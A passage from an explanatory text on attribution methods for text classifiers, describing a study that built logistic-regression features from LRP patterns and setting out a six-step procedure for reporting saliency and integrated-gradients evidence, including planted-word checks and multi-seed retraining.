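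4. They turned the patterns into nine new features for their logistic regression.
5. They tested the enlarged model on articles from the news website that had supplied the training data, and on articles from a newspaper.

These nine features raised accuracy on the newspaper articles to 80.6%, a significant improvement. On the website's articles, the increase from 88.9% to 89.6% was not significant. The researchers did not compare these features with others found without LRP, for example by counting which words are more common in each class. The result therefore supports the features more than it supports the attributions, which is enough when LRP is used to generate hypotheses.

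### A reporting procedure

A report that uses gradient saliency or IG as evidence should let readers see what the claim is about and how easily it could have come out differently. Six steps cover the main risks:

1. State whether the claim concerns one saved classifier or classifiers trained in this way, and keep the exact weights.
2. Fix the reduction, output target, baseline input, number of steps and number of highlighted tokens before looking at any explanations.
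3. Plant words with a known effect in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of model on it, and report how often the method finds them.
4. If the claim goes beyond one classifier, retrain with at least ten seeds. Report the accuracies, the share of texts with matching labels, and the distribution of overlaps between pairs of models, next to the overlap expected by chance and the overlap with a random head.
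5. Edit the highlighted words and an equal number of random words, and report both effects.
6. Include the texts on which the method failed or the seeds disagreed.

Ten seeds are enough to expose severe instability, but they cannot guarantee stability. If a word is among the top tokens for all ten, it could still be missing for up to 26% of new seeds, because a word missing that often has about a 5% chance ($0.74^{10}$) of appearing in all ten. Lowering the limit from 26% to 5% takes 59 seeds. A classifier like the CamemBERT model trains in about eight minutes, so ten seeds take about 80 minutes. If a model is too expensive to retrain, the fourth step is impossible, and the report should limit its claims to the saved model.
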